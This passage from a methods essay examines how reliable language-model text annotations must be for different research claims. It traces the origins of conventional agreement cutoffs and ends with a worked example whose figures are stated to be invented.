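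Finally, the correction replaces the model's reading of a concept with the human one, so it can't remove mistakes in the human labels. If those labels are noisy and serve as a predictor, the corrected result will still be attenuated. For emotive rhetoric, the political science task on which three students agreed about barely half the texts, correcting toward one student's labels would reproduce that student's reading. In such cases, it is more honest to report a range that allows for the ambiguous texts than a single corrected estimate.

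## How high reliability must be for different claims

Researchers usually compare a reliability coefficient with a textbook cutoff, such as 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Most of these cutoffs began as someone's judgment about a particular kind of study. For many claims about a question-answer feature, researchers can instead calculate how high reliability must be.

### Where the usual cutoffs come from

The 0.8 threshold that text researchers use goes back to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Reidsma and Carletta explain in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that Krippendorff wrote that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when alpha is below 0.8. Carletta introduced the threshold to computational linguistics in 1996, along with 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, and applied both to kappa.

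Krippendorff later became stricter, and in 2004 he called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a help page for text-coding software, gives his 2019 advice, which is to reject data with an alpha below 0.667, accept 0.800 in most cases, and demand more if the result could endanger someone's life. According to the page, an alpha of 0.800 means that 80% of the data is coded better than chance. That is true if both coders guess on the same fifth of the texts, but if each guesses on an independently chosen fifth, alpha is only 0.64.

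Observed correlations shrink gradually as reliability falls, with no sudden change at 0.8. Suppose two hand-coded variables have a true correlation of 0.30. If both have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.24, which is statistically significant with about 67 texts. If both have a reliability of 0.7, it is 0.21, which requires about 88 texts. Krippendorff's remark may well have suited the small studies of the time, but it has little relevance to a collection of 10,000 passages.

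The cutoff also applies specifically to replicability, one of three kinds of reliability that Krippendorff distinguishes in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*. Stability means that a coder repeats their own answers, replicability that independent coders give the same answers from the same written instructions, and accuracy that the answers match a trusted standard. Replicability is stronger evidence than stability and weaker than accuracy, and Krippendorff recommends it because trusted standards are rare. Two runs of one model show only stability, so an alpha of 0.95 between them doesn't meet Krippendorff's requirement.

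The verbal labels for kappa come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and used them to have consistent words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists judged how likely patients were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair".

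Researchers still use a cutoff of 0.6 for kappa. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement. It reports an average kappa of 0.118 between three models that annotated treatment advice, which is too low under any plausible cutoff.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) had seven models classify 186 claims by the strength of their causal language and of the method behind them. The researchers chose an alpha threshold of 0.6 before seeing the data. Alpha was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the language, so they reported that the language rating had failed. Fixing the threshold in advance was good practice, but the interval for the language rating reached 0.62, so its true alpha could be above or below 0.6.

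The study then subtracts one rating from the other to measure overclaiming. The paper cautions that this difference inherits the moderate agreement on language, but the problem is probably worse. For two ratings with equal variances and unrelated errors, the reliability of the difference is

$$\frac{\bar r - r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reliability of the two ratings and $r_{12}$ is their correlation. If the ratings correlate at 0.3, the difference has a reliability of only (0.61 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.44.

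The 0.7 cutoff comes from psychological testing. Researchers usually credit it to Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook, but *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) shows that Nunnally recommended 0.70 only for the early stages of research, to save time and effort. His 1967 edition had accepted 0.50 or 0.60 at that stage. For basic research he recommended 0.80, and for important decisions about individuals at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. In 11 journals over five years, Lance and colleagues found 40 articles that cited the book for the 0.70 cutoff, and only four concerned early-stage research or the development of a new scale.

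Nunnally did support the reliability required for individual scores with a calculation. At a reliability of 0.90, the typical error in one person's score is √0.10, or about 0.32, times the standard deviation of all the scores. Nunnally considered an error of that size uncomfortably large.

Under the attenuation formula, the observed correlation between a feature with reliability $r$ and a perfectly measured outcome is $\sqrt{r}$ times the true correlation. The table compares the conventional reliability levels with two derived from this formula.

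| Reliability | Share of the correlation kept | Where the level comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 80% | Calculation |
| 0.667 | 82% | Convention (Krippendorff's floor) |
| 0.70 | 84% | Convention (Nunnally, early research) |
| 0.80 | 89% | Convention (Krippendorff; Nunnally, basic research) |
| 0.81 | 90% | Calculation |
| 0.90 | 95% | Convention (Nunnally, individuals) |

The share rises smoothly, so there is little reason to accept a feature at 0.81 and reject one at 0.79.

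### Random and patterned disagreement

Reidsma and Carletta argue that the form of disagreement matters more than its amount. They simulated 3,000 items, each with a feature and one of five correct labels, and then changed some labels to imitate coders' mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items to predict the labels and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the altered labels and once against the correct ones.

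When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the altered ones, even when kappa was low, because random mistakes contain no pattern to learn. Accuracy still fell as kappa fell. When the simulated coder overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score against the altered labels was misleadingly high. This happened only below a kappa of about 0.55 if the feature predicted the label very strongly, but it could happen even above 0.8 if the feature predicted the label weakly.

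Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for such patterns by taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether their labels are related. This doesn't work for yes/no labels, because every disagreement is between a yes and a no. It is more useful to check whether one rater gave most of the yeses in these disagreements, and whether disagreements are more common when the outcome is high.

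Defenders of cutoffs reply that a network's success in learning some labels doesn't show that the labels mean anything. If raters can't apply the same instructions in the same way, it is unclear what they have measured. Krippendorff makes a similar point, that unreliable data leave researchers unsure what they are analyzing. This reply is strong for interpretive claims, which are about what a feature means. But it supports requiring evidence that independent raters share an understanding of the concept, not a cutoff of 0.800 or any other particular number. The two sides are also closer than they sound, since Krippendorff advises looking for structure in the disagreement.

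In *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, Craggs and McGee Wood reject any "magic threshold" for acceptable agreement. They suggest requiring stronger evidence for a correlation when agreement is lower. With a single question and purely random errors, this is stricter than necessary, because random errors can hide a relationship but can't create one.

Their advice makes more sense for a long question set. Suppose a researcher tests 100 questions at the 5% level, and 10 of them are really related to the outcome. About 4.5 of the other 90 will appear related by chance. If the answers are reliable enough to detect 80% of the real relationships, the researcher finds 8 real ones and about 4.5 false ones. If noise cuts the detection rate to 30%, the researcher finds only 3 real ones and still about 4.5 false ones.

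### People as the benchmark

A fixed cutoff can also be higher than the agreement people achieve. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, alpha between the students averaged 0.61 on the seven more reliable tasks, below Krippendorff's minimum.

Some researchers therefore use human agreement as the standard. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) takes the experts' median weighted kappa, 0.58, as its threshold for high agreement. The model exceeded it on 15 of 21 aspects of empathic communication. However, the threshold was easier for the model to reach because the paper compares the model with the median of the experts' ratings, which is less noisy than one expert's.

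*Auto-Features* (2026), a study of car advertisements, reports a kappa of 0.682 between a person and a model and 0.641 between two people. The first figure covers all 1,301 tasks, but the second covers only the 108 that two people did. Because the samples differ, the researchers claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional human annotator, not that it is better.

That is a reasonable standard for replacing an annotator, but a researcher also has to specify whose annotations the model should match. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) points out that a domain expert, a defined group of annotators and a range of perspectives are different targets. Even a model that matches the right target may not be reliable enough for a particular claim.

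### Working back from the claim

Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, show how to set a reliability threshold to suit its purpose. They used simulations to estimate the error in their test results at each level of alpha, then chose a threshold based on how much error they could accept. When they applied this method to newly trained evaluators, all had agreement above 0.9, but one still failed because their error was too high.

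Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies a similar principle to psychology, where the evidence a study needs grows with its claim. A researcher who uses a model to classify texts needs to show accuracy, robustness to changes in the prompt and, for probabilities, good calibration. A claim that the model itself is anxious needs far more. Claims based on classified texts also differ in what they need:

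| Claim | Comparison that matters most | Level needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question set predicts the outcome | Runs, including later ones | No minimum | Test on new items |
| This question is related to the outcome | People, for errors that depend on the outcome | No minimum, but lower reliability requires more items | Calculation |
| The relationship is about this strong | Wordings, models and people | 0.81 to keep 90% of it, 0.64 to keep 80% | Calculation, after choosing the acceptable loss |
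| This question matters more than that one | Wordings and models, for both questions | About 0.5 to 0.95 | Calculation, from how much the concepts overlap |
| This concept has no effect | People | Depends on the smallest effect that matters | Calculation |
| This text has the concept | People or known answers | A chosen share of correct yeses, such as 95% | Choice; Nunnally's 0.90 is a convention |

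A claim about prediction needs no minimum reliability because the score on new items already reflects any accuracy lost to noise in the model's answers. That loss was small when Benara and colleagues replaced LLaMA-3 with a model that imitated it using less compute. But the score holds only for the model and prompt that produced the answers. If the provider retires the model, the researcher has to test the predictions again with its replacement.

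### Relationships and their size

For a claim that one question is related to the outcome, low reliability mainly increases the amount of data needed. With perfect answers, a researcher needs about 194 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20. With a reliability of 0.5, the researcher needs about 390, and with 0.23, the value in the earlier example of rare place mentions, about 850. A researcher with 10,000 passages can therefore use quite noisy answers.

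However, adding more passages doesn't help if the model gives more false positives when the outcome is high. To check for this, the researcher needs to have people label a random sample, then compare the model's errors at high and low values of the outcome. Even perfect reliability between runs, wordings or models can't replace this check.

If the claim is about the size of the correlation between a concept and an outcome, the researcher has to decide how much shrinkage from measurement error is acceptable. If the annotation errors are random and the outcome is measured perfectly, a reliability of 0.81 shrinks the correlation by 10%, and a reliability of 0.64 shrinks it by 20%. These figures apply to a reliability that counts differences between prompt wordings and between models as error. A retest correlation of 0.81 would not be enough, because it leaves those differences out.

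### Comparing two questions

Suppose that one question's concept has a true correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, and another's has 0.3. The observed correlations are 0.4√r₁ and 0.3√r₂, which are equal when

$$\frac{r_2}{r_1} = \left(\frac{0.4}{0.3}\right)^2 = 1.78.$$

For this comparison, equal reliabilities matter more than high ones. The weaker concept looks stronger once its answers are about 1.8 times as reliable as the stronger concept's, for example 0.9 against 0.5. If both questions had a reliability of 0.5, both correlations would be too small, but their order would be right.

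Equal reliabilities aren't enough in a regression with overlapping concepts. Suppose that only the first concept affects the outcome, that the two concepts correlate at $c$, and that both questions have reliability $r$. Putting the attenuated correlations into the earlier formula for regression weights gives

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{c\,(1-r)}{1-c^2 r}.$$

The ratio should be 0. Keeping the false weight below a tenth of the real one requires these reliabilities:

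| Correlation between the concepts | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 |

Most cutoffs would accept a reliability of 0.8, but at that level, if two concepts correlate at 0.8, the regression weight on the irrelevant question is a third as large as the weight on the relevant one. In the earlier example of physical settings and travel, the reliabilities were also unequal, and the irrelevant question got the larger weight. A regression with dozens of questions has no such simple formula, but a researcher can simulate data with the estimated reliabilities and see how often the largest weight goes to the wrong question.

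### No effect

Noise makes real effects look small, so a claim that a concept has no effect needs evidence that the answers were reliable enough to detect one. Suppose the observed correlation over 1,000 items is 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.052 to 0.072. With perfectly reliable answers, the researcher could rule out true correlations above 0.072. With a reliability of 0.81, that limit rises to 0.072 / √0.81 = 0.08, and with 0.23 it rises to 0.15. To rule out a true correlation of 0.10, reliability must be at least (0.072 / 0.10)² = 0.52.

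Comparing runs can be particularly misleading here. The rule that searched for "grief" gave the same answers every time, but those answers correlated with the truth at only 0.43. With that rule, the same result would allow a true correlation of 0.072 / 0.43 = 0.17, even if the rule's mistakes were unrelated to the outcome. The researcher therefore needs human labels to estimate how closely the answers follow the concept. Even then, mistakes that depend on the outcome could cancel out a real effect.

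### A single text

Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015), in *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, call it misguided to use a reliability threshold such as Nunnally's 0.90 as a rule for judging single texts. Reliability describes how well scores distinguish the members of a group, not how precise any one score is. For example, more varied responses in Yagubyan's study would have raised the reliability of GPT-4o-mini's scores from 0.58 to 0.92 without making any single score more precise. The textbook page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* likewise warns that kappa is hard to interpret in terms of a single observation.

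For yes/no answers, the useful figure is the share of yeses that are correct. If a model says yes to 90% of passages that mention a place and 5% of those that don't, 82% of its yeses are correct when 20 of 100 passages mention a place, but only 27% are when 2 of 100 do. To make 95% of the yeses correct, the rate of false yeses would have to fall from 5% to about 1.2% in the first collection and 0.1% in the second. When a conclusion depends on one text, having someone read it is usually easier than lowering the rate that far.

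### A worked report

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a brain region responds more strongly to passages that mention a place. Model A answers "Does the text mention a place?" once for each of 10,000 passages. The researcher then draws 200 passages at random from the half with the stronger responses and 200 from the other half. For these 400, the researcher collects a second run, answers to three other wordings, answers from Model B, and labels from two people who work independently from the same written definition. The report might look like this (all the figures are invented):

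| Statistic | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, Model A, all passages | 18% | 17% to 19% |
| Kappa, two runs of Model A | 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Split-prompt reliability, average of four wordings | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Implied reliability of one wording | 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Kappa, Model A and Model B | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Kappa, two people | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Kappa, Model A and first person | 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
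| Kappa, Model A and second person | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| Model A's yeses that the first person confirmed | 55 of 71 (77%) | 66% to 86% |

The raters say yes about equally often, so the kappas are close to correlations. Based on the two runs alone, the feature would keep √0.91, or 95%, of a true correlation. The estimate is lower when the human labels are included. If the two people's errors are unrelated to each other's and to the model's, each person's answers correlate with their shared reading at √0.80 = 0.89, and Model A's answers correlate with that reading at about 0.69 / 0.89 = 0.77. The feature would then keep about 77% of a true correlation, just short of the 80% level.

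Across all 10,000 passages, Model A labels "yes" 24% of the passages with stronger responses and 12% of the others, a gap of 12 percentage points. In the sample of 400, the gap is 11.5 points using Model A's labels and 11 using the first person's. Subtracting that half-point difference from the full result gives 11.5 points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 18. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 400 human labels.

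The researcher can therefore claim that passages with stronger responses more often mention a place, by the first person's reading of the written definition. The report doesn't support the claim that the region responds to places rather than to travel. That would require the same statistics for the travel question, and if the two concepts correlate at 0.8, both questions would need a reliability of about 0.95. Averaging the four wordings would raise reliability across wordings from 0.69 to 0.90, but every answer would still depend on how Model A classifies places. The researcher also can't rely on any particular yes, since the first person rejected almost a quarter of them.
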